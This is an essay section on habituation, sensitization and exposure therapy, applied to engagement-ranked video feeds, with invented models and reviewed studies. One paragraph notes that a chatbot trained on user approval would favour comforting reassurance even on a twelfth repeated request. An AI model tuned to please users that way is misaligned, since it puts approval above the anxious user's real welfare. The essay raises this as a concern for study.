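Simple arithmetic can show how the two processes combine. Suppose that the reaction to the nth exposure is

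reaction = I × 0.8^(n−1) + S

where I is the intensity of the stimulus for this person. The first part is habituation: the direct reaction loses a fifth of its strength with every exposure. S is sensitization. It starts at 0, and after each exposure it changes to

new S = d × old S + 0.6 × (I − 5)

The last term applies only when I exceeds 5, so mild stimuli do not sensitize anyone. The number d is the share of earlier arousal that remains at the next exposure. It is high when exposures are close together and low when there is time to calm down between them.

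| Exposure | Mild (I = 4) | Intense, little time to calm down (I = 8, d = 0.9) | Intense, more time to calm down (I = 8, d = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

At the third exposure in the middle column, for example, the direct reaction has fallen to 8 × 0.64 = 5.12 and S has risen to 0.9 × 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.42, for a total of 8.54. Habituation is equally strong in every column, but here the arousal builds up faster than the direct reaction declines. In the last column, most of the arousal fades between exposures, so the reaction rises slightly at first and then falls.

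The numbers are invented, including the threshold of 5. The model also leaves out one effect of spacing. A longer gap lets arousal fade, but it also lets habituation wear off, so the direct reaction climbs back towards 8. Which effect is larger will depend on the person and the stimulus. If the middle column continued indefinitely, the reaction would approach 18, whereas a real person would eventually be exhausted or put the phone down.

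Still, the model shows why two people can respond in opposite ways to the same feed. A video listing everything a thin woman ate that day might have an intensity of 2 for most viewers, who soon stop noticing such videos. It might have an intensity of 8 for a woman with anorexia, whose reaction may grow stronger with repeated exposure.

### Other theories, and a word with several meanings

Two other theories of habituation rival the dual-process theory. In Sokolov's comparator theory, the brain builds a model of a stimulus and reacts to any mismatch between the two, so the reaction weakens as the stimulus becomes familiar. In Wagner's SOP ("sometimes opponent processes") theory, a stimulus has less effect if it is already active in short-term memory, either because it has just occurred or because the surroundings have brought it to mind. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated SOP on a computer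 and reproduced all ten standard features of habituation.

The theories differ in ways that matter for a feed. If surroundings help bring a stimulus to mind, habituation should be partly specific to the place where it developed. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that it sometimes is. Someone who has become used to accident videos on the sofa may not be used to them on a night bus. SOP also allows that a place where an unpleasant stimulus keeps occurring can itself become emotionally arousing, which strengthens the reaction to the stimulus and hides any habituation. A user might therefore begin to feel tense on opening an app, although the simulations did not test this.

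Researchers understand sensitization less well than habituation. Poon and Young complain that it has no consistent taxonomy, which has caused "considerable confusion and controversy". The word can mean a reaction that grows as one stimulus repeats, such as the sting of chilli extract on the tongue. It can also mean a reaction that something else strengthens, as when an injury makes a gentle touch painful.

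In research on trauma, "sensitization" describes changes over years. *Stress dynamics that maintain posttraumatic stress disorder across 20 years* reports that people with more severe exposure to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had stronger symptoms in response to later stress. Nobody knows whether this shares a mechanism with the sensitization of a rat's startle reflex. The laboratory laws can guide research on people who watch distressing media, but they cannot establish how those people react.

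### Two attacks and 4,165 Americans

The best-known evidence of such a cycle in media use comes from Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*. They surveyed a national sample of Americans within weeks of the Boston Marathon bombings of April 2013, which killed three people, and again six months and two years later. A fourth survey began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. The analysis included the 4,165 people who answered at least two surveys.

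People who spent more hours a day on coverage of the bombings had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress six months later. Those with more symptoms worried more about future disasters at the two-year survey. Both the earlier symptoms and the worry predicted more hours spent on coverage of the nightclub shooting and more acute stress after it. People who spent more hours on that coverage also tended to have more acute stress.

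| Link | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Bombing coverage and symptoms six months later | 0.33 |
| Symptoms and worry at two years | 0.44 |
| Worry and hours of nightclub coverage | 0.23 |
| Hours of nightclub coverage and acute stress | 0.40 |

These correlations are unadjusted, and the weakest accounts for only about 5% of the differences in viewing. The links remained when the researchers adjusted for income, education, earlier diagnoses of anxiety or depression, past experience of violence and several other characteristics.

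The motive behind the proposed cycle is understandable. A woman who fears another attack may follow the news to feel less uncertain, as people do when they look up a symptom. If the news shows her stretchers and blood, she may end up more frightened than before and have more reason to check again.

But the researchers didn't assign these people to watch more or less, so an anxious temperament could have led some of them to watch more, report more symptoms and worry more in every survey, without any of these causing the others. Adjusting for diagnoses only partly solves this, because 82% of the sample had none and many anxious people never see a doctor. The researchers also added some links to their model after seeing how well it fitted the data. Participants reported their viewing hours from memory. Those who stayed in the study were older, wealthier and more often white than those who left.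 Thompson and colleagues argue that this may have made the links look weaker than they are in the population, since these groups tended to report less distress.

The study also did not measure sensitization directly. That would require showing that a person reacted more strongly to the same kind of coverage the second time, but the two attacks were different events followed by different questionnaires. The analysis shows which people watched and suffered more than others, not whether anyone's viewing grew. Average viewing fell from 6.1 hours a day after the bombings to 3.2 after the shooting. The results are consistent with media exposure sensitizing some people, but also roughly consistent with some people being more easily distressed to begin with.

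*It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024), a review by members of the same research group, reports that people who had seen bloody images of the Boston bombings more often had more symptoms six months later, even after adjusting for their total hours of coverage. This fits the laboratory rule about intensity. But the review also reports that Americans who chose to watch part of the Islamic State's beheading videos had experienced more violence in their lives and were more afraid of terrorism, so fear may lead people to watch graphic images as well as result from watching them.

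### Evidence that people get used to distressing material

In laboratories, healthy people habituate to unpleasant pictures. Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025), in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive*, showed more than 300 participants, mostly students, the same emotional images ten times, for five seconds each time. In their first experiment, which used the pictures each person had found most upsetting, reactions started at about 25 on a 30-point scale and fell by 0.45 points per repetition, or roughly 4 points (a sixth) over the ten viewings. This decline is much slower than the fifth per exposure in the numerical model.

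Reactions to pleasant images faded faster than reactions to unpleasant ones. Anxious participants got used to unpleasant images as quickly as calm participants did, which counts against the idea that anxious people cannot habituate. But pleasant images lost their effect on anxious participants sooner than on calm ones. If feeds work similarly, comedy clips might lose their effect on an anxious user before frightening clips do. However, the participants were rating still photographs and did not have anxiety disorders as a group.

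In *The dynamic features of long-term habituation of negative emotions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fifty healthy men looked at the same 80 unpleasant images every day for seven days. Half the men saw moderately intense images and half saw highly intense ones. Over the week, their ratings of arousal fell, their pupils widened less, and their daily changes in cortisol, a stress hormone, shrank. Cortisol declined more steeply in the high-intensity group, so stronger material did not prevent habituation here. The study excluded men with a history of psychiatric illness and, for ethical reasons, the most extreme images. Men with higher trait anxiety showed less habituation in their pupils, which fits poorly with Yartsev's result and suggests that the link between anxiety and habituation depends on what is measured.

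Police investigators see far worse material, and their experience is closer to that of someone with a disturbing feed. For *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* (2020), Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues interviewed 22 staff of an English police force who view evidence such as child sexual abuse and extreme violence. Twelve described becoming desensitized. One investigator felt physically sick at first, but after a few weeks it was "almost nothing really". The interviews probably overstate how well people adapt in general, because those who could not bear the work have likely left.

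News about COVID-19 provides a weaker example of desensitization than the researchers who studied it suggest. *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (Stevens, Oh and Taylor, 2021) compared 1,465 news articles from 2020 with the tweets that shared them. Tweets were more likely to contain anxious words when the articles they shared contained more of them. Anxious wording in tweets became less common after American deaths passed about 134,000, which is consistent with desensitization.

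The stronger claim is that frightening articles became less frightening. If so, the link between anxiety in the article and anxiety in the tweet should have weakened as deaths rose. The study tested this in six comparisons. None was statistically significant, and in two the link had, if anything, grown stronger. The researchers also did not follow individuals, so the people tweeting in November may have differed from those tweeting in March.

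How a story is told may matter as much as how often it is told. Wormwood, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, tested Boston residents three times around the first anniversary of the marathon bombings. Participants reported more distress, and blinked harder at sudden noises, when recent coverage of the marathon used more negative words. Blinks were weakest just before the 2014 race, even though there was more coverage then. They averaged about 20 microvolts at that visit, compared with 34 at the first and 27 at the last, which took place mostly in the autumn.

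This pattern suggests that heavy coverage is not enough to make people jumpy, and that ten articles about rescuers may do less harm than one about the injured. But habituation could also explain it. Everyone took the same noise test on each visit. The first two visits were only weeks apart, and the last came months later, so the blinks could have declined with repetition and then partly recovered. The researchers may be right about tone, but three visits are too few to separate its effect from everything else that changed in between.

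### Whether numbness is harmless

Becoming numb can be useful. An investigator who felt sick at every image could not do the job, and people still have to buy food during an epidemic. Weakening fear is also a traditional aim of exposure therapy. But a weaker reaction does not always mean that someone is well.

Denk-Florea and colleagues interviewed 22 people, of whom 12 described desensitization and 19 described intrusive images or thoughts, so at least nine described both. A person can therefore be calm while viewing the evidence and still see it in their mind at night. Two interviewees were uneasy about their own calm and wondered whether it was changing their sense of right and wrong. The calm also didn't always last. One technician had children during a break from the work and found it much harder on returning.

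Numbness can also remove a useful warning. Stevens and colleagues worry that people who no longer felt alarmed by the pandemic stopped taking precautions. For a woman with an eating disorder, alarm at a picture of an emaciated body may help keep her from imitating it. If the fiftieth such picture looks ordinary to her, a study that measured only fear would record an improvement, even though her idea of a normal body had shifted in a dangerous direction. This example is hypothetical, but it shows why studies of harm need to measure beliefs and behaviour as well as distress.

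### Could a feed prevent habituation?

Researchers can easily produce habituation in a laboratory by showing a viewer the same picture repeatedly, whether or not the viewer is still interested. A feed, however, rarely shows the same clip twice. Kinds of video that no longer hold a user's attention should also rank lower and be replaced by others.

This suggests the hypothesis that a feed may keep users from getting used to upsetting content by constantly varying what it shows and dropping whatever has become dull. Suppose a man with health anxiety has watched several videos about brain tumours and starts to skip them. The feed then shows him a video about heart failure in young athletes, which he watches to the end. While he is watching videos about hearts, his reaction to brain tumours has time to recover, and a month later a tumour video may hold his attention again.

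In the numerical model, the direct reaction never declines if every exposure is completely new. With an intense stimulus and time to calm down between exposures (I = 8, d = 0.4), the reaction then rises from 8 to 9.8, 10.5, 10.8 and 10.9, instead of falling to 6.2. With a mild stimulus, it stays at 4. Variety would therefore do little harm to most viewers, but it could matter a great deal to those who already find the subject intense.

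Some findings suggest that novelty and unpredictability may limit habituation. The police staff said they still reacted strongly to novel content after they had got used to the rest. In a doctoral thesis on habituation, Dissegna found that animals' freezing response to a loud sound habituated less when the next repetition was harder to predict, and the next item in a feed is also hard to predict.

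The best objection comes from the same police staff. Most of the reactions they described faded, even though their cases contained enormous numbers of different images. People evidently habituate to kinds of material as well as to single pictures. If getting used to one clip carries over partly to the next, so that the direct reaction loses a tenth each time instead of a fifth, the reaction in the model goes 8, 9.0, 9.0, 8.6, 8.2. Variety would then only delay habituation. To prevent it, a feed would need a continuing supply of new kinds of upsetting video, which might run out.

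Attention is also an unreliable sign of distress, since a user may keep watching videos that no longer frighten him, or skip one because it frightens him too much. A feed that drops topics once they become dull to users could also protect them. If the man with health anxiety loses interest in tumours, his feed may move on to football.

None of the studies described here tested this on a feed, but an experiment could. Researchers could recruit healthy volunteers who are mildly uneasy about some subject, such as spiders, and randomly divide them into four groups that watch the same number of clips. The first group would see a few clips repeatedly, the second would see a new clip each time, and the third would get a feed that adapts to each person's watch time. Each person in the fourth group would see the clips that the feed chose for a partner in the third, so both would see equally varied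 clips, but only the partner's watch time would affect the selection.

All the volunteers would watch the same test clip before and after the exposure while the researchers recorded their ratings and a bodily measure such as sweating. The follow-up test should be done both immediately and some days later, because short-lived sensitization can mask habituation. If the hypothesis is right, reactions should decline most in the group with repeated clips and least in the group with the adaptive feed. If new clips calm people as well as repeated ones do, variety is not what keeps reactions from weakening. If the adaptive feed and its paired copy have the same effect, removing clips that bore people is not the cause either.

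Donated viewing histories could show whether anything similar happens outside the laboratory. Researchers would look for users whose watch time on a distressing subject was falling, then check whether the feed offered a new variant and watch time rose again. These records don't measure fear, so they could show the pattern of exposure but not how it affected the viewer.

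## Fear and compulsion: therapeutic exposure compared with a personalized feed

Therapists treat many fears by having patients face them. A woman afraid of spiders might start with photographs, move on to a spider in a closed jar, and finish by letting one walk across her hand. A feed that fills with spiders could therefore look like free treatment. If it were, the people who seem most at risk from repeated exposure would benefit most.

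Exposure therapy is effective for anxiety disorders, especially specific phobias, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), according to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues, 2025). But *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to half of patients do not achieve clinically significant gains, even with a trained therapist planning every step.

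### How exposure therapy works

Fears last partly because people avoid what they are afraid of. A man who crosses the road whenever he sees a dog never finds out that most dogs would have ignored him, and the relief he feels makes him more likely to cross again. In exposure therapy, he repeatedly encounters dogs under safe conditions and learns to stay instead of escaping. The encounters can be real, imagined or simulated in virtual reality. The therapist and patient usually begin by ranking the feared situations in a "fear hierarchy". Most treatments start with mild or moderate situations and work upwards, while in "flooding" the patient starts with the most feared situation.

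According to the habituation account, fear wears off with repetition. Foa and Kozak, who developed an influential version of this account, expected a patient's fear to rise at the start of a session, fall before the end, and be lower at the next session. Berwian and colleagues report that researchers no longer consider it necessary for fear to fall within a session, because the evidence does not support that requirement.

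Craske and colleagues proposed a different account, inhibitory learning. A frightened person expects something bad to happen, such as an audience laughing at her. When she gives a talk and nobody laughs, the mismatch between expectation and outcome, called expectancy violation, creates a new memory in which speaking is safe. The old memory survives and competes with the new one. This would explain why fear often returns after successful treatment, whether with time, in a new place or after another bad experience.

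A standard learning rule describes the change in expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 100 if the feared event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the person's learning rate, between 0 and 1. Suppose the speaker is 80% sure that people will laugh, and nobody does. Her expectation falls to 80 − 0.65 × 80 = 28% if her learning rate is 0.65, but only to 64% if it is 0.2.

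Berwian and colleagues add that a person may treat a new situation as having its own rules instead of revising an old expectation. Fear then drops quickly, but it can return in full when the old situation comes back. This matters for screens because someone who watches many harmless spiders on a phone could learn only that spiders on phones are harmless, and still be afraid of a spider in the bath.

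### Tests of expectancy violation

If exposure works by violating patients' expectations, patients whose expectations are more wrong should improve more. *Change of Threat Expectancy as Mechanism of Exposure-Based Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* (Pittig, Heinig and colleagues, 2023) tested this using records of 8,484 exposure exercises. Before each exercise, patients estimated how likely the feared event was. Afterwards, they rated to what extent it had happened and how likely it would be next time. On average, the exercises contradicted 71% of the threat patients expected, but their expectations fell by only 48%.

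Patients who lowered their expectations more also improved more, but the size of the mismatch did not predict improvement. The best predictor was the learning rate, which averaged 0.65 but was below 0.5 for a quarter of patients. These are correlations, so patients who were recovering for some other reason may have found it easier to change their expectations.

Experiments that emphasize expectations have had mixed results. Kooistra, Schoorl and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD*, randomly assigned 60 patients to one of two 90-minute sessions. In one, patients said what they most feared would happen while they recounted their trauma, such as fainting, and then checked whether it had. In the other, they recounted the trauma for about an hour without discussing predictions. A week later, symptoms had fallen about equally in both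 groups. The study was too small to detect anything but a large difference, and a single session may be too short to produce one.

Focusing on expectations did help with fear of public speaking. *Cognitive restructuring before exposure therapy or behavioral experiments* (2025) randomly assigned 249 anxious adults to three kinds of session. Those who tested their predictions by speaking, or who challenged them beforehand, became less anxious than those who practised speaking without discussing what they expected. Challenging predictions beforehand worked about as well as testing them during the exercise. A speaker can see within minutes whether an audience is laughing, but Kooistra and colleagues suggest that predictions about a traumatic memory are often harder to test.

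Treanor and colleagues compared full courses of treatment based on the two accounts in 89 adults with social anxiety or panic disorder. Both worked equally well on the main outcomes, according to Simply Psychology's *New Exposure Therapy Focus Improves Anxiety Treatment*. The version built on testing predictions had some secondary advantages. After treatment, 43% of its patients had improved substantially on a self-report measure of anxiety, compared with 13% in the habituation version. Its patients also spent less time on exposure, an average of 11 minutes per session instead of 28. In a 2025 conference poster, *Traditional Exposure Therapy Versus the Inhibitory Learning Approach*, Nadel, Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches among 1,328 people treated for OCD.

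Some results favour habituation. Hilleke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy*, studied 268 patients with panic disorder and agoraphobia, who tended to expect more fear than they felt. The gap between expected and actual fear stayed about the same throughout treatment and didn't predict recovery, but a fall in expected fear did. However, the study asked patients how frightened they would be, not whether they expected a feared outcome such as a heart attack.

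People can also expect harm less without feeling less threatened. In the online experiment reported in *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* (Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann, 2023), 101 people learned that a sphere changing size on their screen could signal a scream. The researchers then switched the screams off and showed half the participants only the sizes that had been most likely to precede a scream. The next day, these participants expected a scream less than the others did, but both groups found the sphere about equally threatening.

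Planned exposure therefore works, but nobody has settled why. Treatments that ignore patients' expectations also help people, so the fact that feeds don't violate expectations does not prove that they must fail. However, both accounts of exposure describe a patient who stays with the feared thing while nothing terrible happens, and a feed does not reliably provide either condition.

### A feed measured against therapy

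The video format does not itself prevent a feed from working as exposure therapy. In *Seeing the Worst or Saying the Words*, Jessup, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) gave 136 adults with a snake phobia several sessions of exposure through videos. Afterwards, participants expected less harm from snakes and got further in a test of how closely they would approach one. One group's videos occasionally showed a snake bite. A week later, this group got further in the approach test than a group that had described their feelings while watching, so a few frightening outcomes did not make the exposure ineffective. Because every group watched snake videos, it is unclear how much participants would have improved just by repeating the tests.

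People with a diagnosed phobia had signed up for these structured sessions. In *Inhibitory Learning during Exposure Treatment in Anorexia Nervosa*, Melles, Duijvis and Jansen (2023) call it a common misconception that merely confronting patients with food is exposure therapy. The table compares what a therapist arranges with what an ordinary engagement-ranked feed does.

| Condition | Exposure therapy | Ordinary feed | Could a feed supply it? |
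|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The patient knows the plan and agrees to it | The next clip arrives unannounced | Yes, by asking first |
| Planned hierarchy | Difficulty follows a plan | Order follows predicted engagement | Yes |
| Stated prediction | The patient says what will happen, then finds out | None | Partly |
| Staying until something is learned | The exercise lasts long enough for a test | One swipe ends it | Partly |
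| No safety behaviours | The therapist looks for them and discourages them | Nobody notices them | Hardly |
| Follow-up | The therapist asks later what has changed | The system counts return visits | Partly |

Consent would be the easiest part of therapeutic exposure to add to a feed, but a warning would not be enough. *Helping or Harming* randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read literary passages with or without trigger warnings and found no evidence that the warnings helped. Warnings may not keep people away either. *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (Flinders University, 2025) describes research in which most people looked at the content anyway, and those with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. Someone who taps through a warning has agreed only to see the content, without the agreed purpose or the chance to discuss the next step that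 a patient has in therapy.

A feed could manage an exposure hierarchy well because it already estimates how each user will react to thousands of clips, and could use similar estimates to order images of spiders from cartoon to close-up. It could also supply variety, which Melles and colleagues recommend because learning that occurs in only one setting may not carry over to others. The same variety that might slow habituation in a feed, according to the earlier hypothesis, could therefore be useful in treatment, provided the patient keeps finding that the harm she expects does not occur.

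Testing a patient's predictions is harder to do through a feed. Melles and colleagues describe a patient who believes that two pieces of chocolate will make her gain half a kilogram by the next day. She writes down the prediction and says how likely it is, eats the chocolate without skipping a meal or exercising to compensate, and weighs herself the next morning. An app could ask for the prediction, but a video of somebody else eating chocolate cannot show what will happen to her. An entertaining video may also show the outcome that a viewer fears. For example, clips in which a spider jumps probably hold more attention than clips in which it sits still.

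Under the learning rule, exposure can teach a person to expect more harm as well as less, depending on which videos the feed selects. For example, suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that a headache like his is a brain tumour, and he learns slowly (α = 0.2). If 60% of the headache videos in his feed end with a tumour, and he treats each one as evidence about himself, his estimate will rise on average to 20%, 28%, 34% and 40% over four videos, and will approach 60% as he watches more. These numbers are invented, and the results with snake bites suggest that people do not always take what happens on film as a guide to their own risk.

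Feeds also make escape very easy. If the woman with the spider phobia flicks past every spider, she gets the same relief as the man who crosses the road, and the ranking system starts showing her fewer spiders. For many people with phobias, then, the likely result is avoidance rather than treatment or flooding. But if a person cannot look away, the app shows them more of what they fear.

Therapists use the term safety behaviours for precautions that let a person face something without finding out that it is safe, such as purging after a meal or bringing a friend to every crowded shop. Someone watching a video may similarly cover half the screen or mute the sound, and the log will still record a completed view. It is unclear how much this matters. Hilleke and colleagues found no link between safety behaviours and patients' fear, though they recorded only whether patients used any. *An integrative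 review of attention biases and their contribution to treatment* (Barry, Vervliet and Hermans, 2015) cites a meta-analysis in which distracted patients did as well overall as focused ones. It also gives the example of a person with a dog phobia who stares at a barking dog's teeth and may never notice the leash. The same could happen in a video feed if a clip shows only the teeth.

Mood may affect how much people learn. In the part of Treanor's trial that tested predictions, Rosenberg and colleagues found that when patients began an exercise expecting harm, those with more unpleasant emotions lowered that expectation less. The analysis covered only 41 people. If the finding holds, someone who scrolls through content about his fears late at night, when he is already miserable, is less likely to learn that they are exaggerated.

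Software can supply some of this structure. *Development of ‘learn to dare!’* describes an online exposure platform for anxious children. *Exposure Therapy With Personalized Real-Time Arousal Detection and Feedback*, a pilot study, measured arousal to adapt exposure for socially anxious adults. The treatment reduced their fear of public speaking but not their general social anxiety, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tried to disprove participants' predictions or vary the settings. Patients can also do much of the exposure alone. Pittig and colleagues found that exercises patients did by themselves contradicted their expectations less than exercises with a therapist did, but still substantially, although these patients were following a plan that a therapist had helped them make.

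### When checking is the symptom

In OCD, unwanted thoughts cause distress, and the person performs an act, called a compulsion, to relieve it. For example, a woman wonders whether she left the gas on. She goes back, sees that it is off and feels better, but twenty minutes later she wonders whether she looked properly. The relief rewarded the checking, so she is more likely to check again when the next doubt comes, and she never learns that the doubt would have faded without a check. Health anxiety can work the same way, with searches, body checks and questions to doctors in place of checking the gas.

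Checking can also reduce the certainty it is meant to provide. In *Repeated Checking Causes Memory Distrust* (2003), van den Hout and Kindt had healthy volunteers repeatedly operate and check a virtual gas stove. Their memory of the last check remained about as accurate as that of people who had checked something else, but it became less vivid and they trusted it less. Because the checks are so similar, each is hard to distinguish from the one before.

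Therapists therefore combine exposure with response prevention, in which the patient faces the trigger without performing the compulsion. *Extinction and beyond* describes a typical patient who fears that blasphemous thoughts will send her to Hell. In treatment she repeats blasphemous statements without saying the prayer for forgiveness that usually calms her. No exercise can show her what happens after death, so expectancy violation cannot explain any improvement in that fear. The paper suggests habituation as one explanation. Omitting the prayer is the important part here, because if she said it after every exposure, she would be practising her compulsion.

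A feed or search engine usually supplies the trigger and the means of checking together. White and Horvitz, who studied online health searches in 2009, found that people looking up common symptoms often moved on to rare and serious illnesses, and that web pages linked headaches with brain tumours far more often than the rarity of tumours justified. In a 2016 survey by Doherty-Torstrick, Walton and Fallon, people with little illness anxiety recalled feeling relieved after checking symptoms online, while those with high illness anxiety recalled feeling more anxious. The survey relied on memory and cannot show that searching caused the anxiety. Its results also suggest that relief after checking does not fully explain why people check again, since some may keep searching in the hope of relief that they rarely get.

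The evidence on asking chatbots for reassurance is more limited, and most of the concern comes from what therapists know about relatives who answer the same question every night. A chatbot could strengthen the cycle of doubt and reassurance more than a relative does, because it is available at any hour and does not get exasperated. Unlike a web page, it can also respond to the exact detail that revived the doubt ("but what if the headache is only on the left?"). A frightened user who now feels calm may well press thumbs-up, so training on approval would favour the comforting answer even on the twelfth request.

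Unlike a list of search results, a chatbot with memory could notice that someone has asked the same medical question twelve times. It could answer the question properly once, then later point out the pattern and suggest waiting before asking again. But it is hard to know when a repeated question is a compulsion. A man whose mole has changed shape since last week has a good reason to ask again, and a chatbot that treats him as anxious could delay a cancer diagnosis. New information is a reason to answer, but anxious people are good at finding it, so its presence doesn't rule out a compulsion.

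### Wanting without liking

Relief does not explain every compulsion. A gambler may bet without feeling anxious beforehand, and may no longer enjoy it much. Robinson and Berridge's 1993 paper *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving* proposed an explanation called incentive sensitization, which separates wanting something from liking it. Repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything that signals it, so the urge grows while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks. This sensitization can last for years after a person stops using the drug.

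Animal research supports the distinction. In a 2003 study by Peciña and colleagues, mice bred to have extra dopamine went after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but their facial reactions to sugar showed no extra pleasure. The theory fits addictive drugs best, because many of them act on dopamine directly. Gambling involves no drug, but unpredictable rewards also engage the dopamine system.

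The evidence on gambling comes mainly from studies of cue reactivity, the response to sights and sounds that signal a chance to bet. In a 2017 brain-scanning study, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues compared 19 people with gambling disorder and 19 healthy people. Pictures of gambling produced a stronger response in the people with gambling disorder in brain areas including the insula, which other research links to craving. This small comparison cannot show that repeated cues caused the stronger response, since these people might have reacted strongly before they first placed a bet.

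If the theory applies to gambling, habituation is a poor guide to how gamblers respond to betting adverts. A recovering gambler who gets a free-bet offer on payday may enjoy the advert no more than he enjoys betting, yet feel more drawn to it than he did years ago. Therapists have tried exposing gamblers to such cues while preventing them from betting, so that the cue stops predicting a bet. The advert on his phone does the reverse, because it includes the button that places the bet. An occasional win is also enough to keep the cue effective.

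People may also use some feeds because they want to, without liking them much. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the TikTok users most likely to be addicted came back after about half as long as the least affected group, but they did not reliably press like more often. This fits the theory, but likes are a crude measure of pleasure, and boredom or habit would produce the same pattern.

### Survivors who seek out reminders

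Some people with PTSD seek out reminders of their trauma, though clinicians usually expect them to avoid these. In *Self-Triggering?*, Bellet, Jones and McNally surveyed 545 people to assess the clinical relevance of this behavior among trauma survivors, and another 360 about how and why they did it. Self-triggering was associated with more severe PTSD symptoms, and for many people it became compulsive. Of their motives, wanting to make sense of the trauma best predicted how often they did it.

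If seeking out reminders worked like exposure therapy, the people who did it most should eventually have fewer symptoms, but the surveys suggest the opposite. This does not prove that self-triggering does harm, since people with the worst symptoms may have the strongest need to understand what happened to them. *Is Avoidance the Only Issue* (Musicaro, Bellet and McNally, 2023) describes a Vietnam veteran who triggered himself for 50 years and cut down only with treatment. A single case cannot establish much, but this one suggests that repetition can fail to help even over decades.

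In his later dissertation, also titled *Self-Triggering*, Bellet (2023) ran a further study of which reminders survivors approach, testing whether they search for meaning while avoiding the emotion or look for material that fits their identity as survivors. The results did not wholly support either explanation, but they suggested that some people may be looking for confirmation of harmful beliefs, such as that the attack was their fault or that nobody can be trusted. Other motives were social, including solidarity with fellow survivors. *A mixed‐methods analysis of survivors’ motives for “self‐triggering” with trauma reminders* analyses 355 people's own explanations and reports that many feel compelled to self-trigger.

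Therapists use reminders too, but they direct the patient's attention. *Cognitive therapy for moral injury in post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a technique in which the therapist deliberately presents a trigger and the patient concentrates on how the present reminder differs from the past trauma. A veteran who hears slow breathing, for example, might notice that he is in an office and holding no rifle. A feed that responds to his interest with more combat footage gives him more reminders without pointing out any differences, though a comment from another veteran might sometimes do so.

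### One week, two users

In this invented example, Ines is afraid of spiders and Mark has health anxiety. They use the same video app, which shows each of them more of whatever they watch longest.

On Monday, Ines sees a video of a large spider running out from behind a picture frame. She is horrified but keeps watching to see where it goes. Mark watches a video of a woman explaining that her headaches turned out to be a tumour. By Tuesday evening, both feeds contain several similar clips. Ines watches hers with a thumb over half the screen. Mark presses his temples, searches for his symptoms and asks a chatbot whether he should worry. It tells him that a tumour is very unlikely, and he feels better for twenty minutes.

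On Wednesday, the app offers both of them something calmer. Ines gets a four-minute video of a zookeeper handling a tarantula. She is sure it will bite him, but she keeps watching, this time without covering the screen, and the spider doesn't bite. Mark gets a video of a doctor accurately explaining that most headaches are harmless. He feels relieved, then replays it three times because he is no longer certain the doctor meant headaches like his.

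On Thursday and Friday, Ines sees more videos of zookeepers and begins to find tarantulas slow. Mark sees more videos of doctors and tumours, and he asks the chatbot about his headache eleven times, adding a new detail each time. On Saturday, Ines finds a spider in her bath. Putting a glass over it herself will teach her how she copes with a real spider, but if she shuts the door and calls a neighbour, her new confidence may remain limited to spiders on her phone. By then, Mark has stopped thinking about tumours because a video about sudden heart failure has led him to check for that instead.

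The calm videos were equally accurate, but Ines learned from hers, while Mark used his as a compulsion. Adding more reassuring doctors to Mark's feed would therefore not be enough to improve it. He might benefit from hearing one tumour story and then not searching, pressing his temples or asking anyone. He could still make a prediction, such as that he won't be able to work that afternoon unless he checks, and then go to work without checking to see whether it comes true.

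Their week and the clinical evidence suggest that exposure is more likely to help under these conditions:

- The person is afraid of something that is unlikely to happen, and the exposure gives a fair picture of how unlikely it is.
- They stay long enough to learn something, at an intensity that leaves them able to pay attention.
- They do not follow it with the check, question, bet or other act that keeps the problem going.
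- They have agreed to it for a purpose and can stop or change the plan.
- They try out what they have learned away from the screen, and someone finds out later whether it lasted.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Ines benefited without a therapist or a plan, and people often outgrow fears by accident. Mark's case depends on what he did afterwards. As long as he keeps checking, a gentler order of videos or a better consent form would probably not help him much. The equivalent act for a gambler is betting, and for some trauma survivors it may be searching for another reminder.

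An engagement-ranked feed has little information about any of this. It records that Ines watched the zookeeper video to the end and that Mark watched the doctor video four times. Based on watch time alone, Mark looks more satisfied.

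## Whether personalized exposure makes people worse

Mark, the man with health anxiety, might have become just as frightened in a week without the app. To know what the feed did to him, someone would have to calculate

effect = symptoms with the personalized feed − symptoms without it

for the same man over the same week, and only one of those two weeks can happen. An earlier week is a poor substitute, and so is another user such as Ines, who has different fears and a different temperament.

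The best substitute is to randomly assign many people to one condition or the other. This makes the groups alike on average, so the feed is the most likely cause of any later difference in symptoms. The result is an average, so it doesn't show which people changed. The table lists the main designs, starting with the one closest to the ideal comparison.

| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
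|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users randomly get a personalized or unpersonalized feed for months | Whether personalization changes symptoms in the people most at risk | Slow, expensive and hard to do without a platform's help |
| Ordinary users' feeds change at random for weeks | Whether the change affects the average user | Few vulnerable participants |
| People watch randomly assigned content for minutes | Whether the content has an immediate effect | No feed, and no measure of lasting illness |
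| The same people answer surveys for months | Whether symptoms follow changes in a person's own exposure | Something else may have changed at the same time |
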